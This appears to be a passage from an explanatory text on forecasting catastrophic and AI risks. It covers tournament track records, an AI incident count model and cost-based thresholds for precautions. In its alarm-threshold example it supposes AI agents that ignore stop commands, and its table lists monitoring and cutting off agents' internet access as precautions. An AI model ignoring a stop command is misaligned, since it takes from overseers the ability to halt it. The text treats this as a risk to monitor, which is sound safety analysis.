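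Comparing several calculations can also reveal an error in one of them. For volcanic eruptions that kill over a million people, Samotsvety first made a rough estimate of 1.5 to 5% per decade from a list of historical eruptions. A calculation from the time since the 1815 Tambora eruption gave 0.5 to 2.4%. A third, from how often eruptions of each size occur and how many cities they could reach, gave 0.1 to 0.5%. The group decided that its list had included too many eruptions, and settled on 0.2 to 2%. It also gave a 21% chance to a catastrophe of this size from a cause it had not listed, which was higher than the chance it gave to one caused by AI. A forecaster with three models might likewise reserve some weight for a model not yet considered.

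When experts disagree about what the world will be like, a separate forecast for each scenario is more informative than one average. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who learns in 2030 which scenario came true can use the matching figure, which they couldn't do with only an average.

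### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that individuals in neither group did better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

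These results favour starting from a background rate or trend. However, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and even a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one happens.

The forecasters did conspicuously badly on AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and contests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. All four questions depended on how fast AI improved, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes only if the questions were independent.

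Steinhardt found the same weakness in an earlier contest, which ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved.

More recent forecasts may have relied on an old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on April 20. At that time, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Both figures imply a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured for its 50% horizon from 2019 to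 2025. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. In the same survey, the median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives this century. Those dates could still be right, but the forecasters' record gives some reason to suspect that they are too late.

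A good record on short-term questions doesn't show whose forecasts of catastrophes to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show this even in principle. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

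That figure is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. Tournaments could therefore test forecasters on rare events in general, but they couldn't supply a thousand independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

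### A forecast of AI incident counts

Incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, but work on AI incidents has mostly explained past cases, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An exception is a model that Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) began at a hackathon. They fitted a rising Poisson rate to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, with a change of slope in 2021 and more weight on recent years.

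Elbashir and colleagues then tested the model on 2022 to 2024, predicting each year using only data from earlier years. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and their data contained 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model had a lower average error only because of 2024. They also adjusted the width of the model's 90% intervals until all three years fell inside, so those years can't show whether the intervals are reliable.

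The model's first real test was its forecast for 2025. The median was 302 incidents, about 17% below the 362 that Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports. Part of the error may come from the records, since the same source puts 2024 at 233 instead of 215. Raising the forecast in proportion would still leave it about 10% too low, which is a respectable result for one year ahead. The forecast for 2030 has a median of 1,902 and a range of 1,250 to 2,500, and it depends much more on whether growth continues. It is also a forecast of recorded incidents, not of harm per use.

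### Setting an alarm threshold in advance

A probability doesn't tell anyone when to act. That also depends on the cost of a false alarm, F, and the cost of a miss, M. If the probability of harm is p, acting wastes (1 − p)F on average, and waiting loses pM. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the event in the earlier example would cost a company $500 million, and a $20 million precaution would prevent it. Taking the precaution wastes $20 million if the event would not have happened anyway. Skipping it when it was needed costs a net $480 million, the loss minus the money saved. On average, the precaution is therefore worth taking if the probability of the event is above 20/500, or 4%.

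| Precaution | Yearly cost | Worth taking if the yearly risk exceeds | Models that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second monitoring system | $50,000 | 0.01% | All three |
| No internet access for agents | $1 million | 0.2% | 2% and 20% |
| Suspending the service | $20 million | 4% | 20% only |

The company can install the monitor without deciding exactly how much weight to give each model. It should also cut off internet access if it gives the worst model a weight of even 0.5%. Only the decision about suspension requires a careful estimate of the weights, because the forecast of 3.75% is just below the threshold, and raising the worst model's weight from 15% to 17% would reverse the decision.

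Forecasters can use the same costs to decide how many incidents should trigger an alarm. Suppose agents ignore a stop command twice a month on average, but would ignore it six times a month if they had a dangerous fault. Suppose also that the chance of such a fault is 2%. Under the Poisson model, each additional case triples the odds that the fault is present.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Cases needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm in a normal month | Chance of an alarm in a month with the fault |
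|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 100 times | 3 | 32% | 94% |

Raising the chance of a fault from 2% to 6% would lower the alarm threshold by only one case. Exposure matters more, because if people used the agents twice as much, four cases a month would be normal and the company would have to recalculate both thresholds.

Choosing the threshold beforehand also makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient alarm. The lower threshold produces a false alarm in almost one normal month in three, and managers will be tempted to raise the threshold after the first few. If they accepted that rate in advance, the false alarms are no reason to change the threshold.

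The formula is less helpful when a miss could mean human extinction. Anyone who treats extinction as bad enough gets a threshold close to zero, and then nearly every precaution seems worthwhile, however expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments have to justify burdensome policies, such as restrictions on openly released AI models, to the people who bear the burden. Englander approvingly quotes their recommendation that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. The monitoring system in the example is such a policy, since it is worth its cost whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. A policy that is worthwhile only at 20% needs evidence that the risk is that high.
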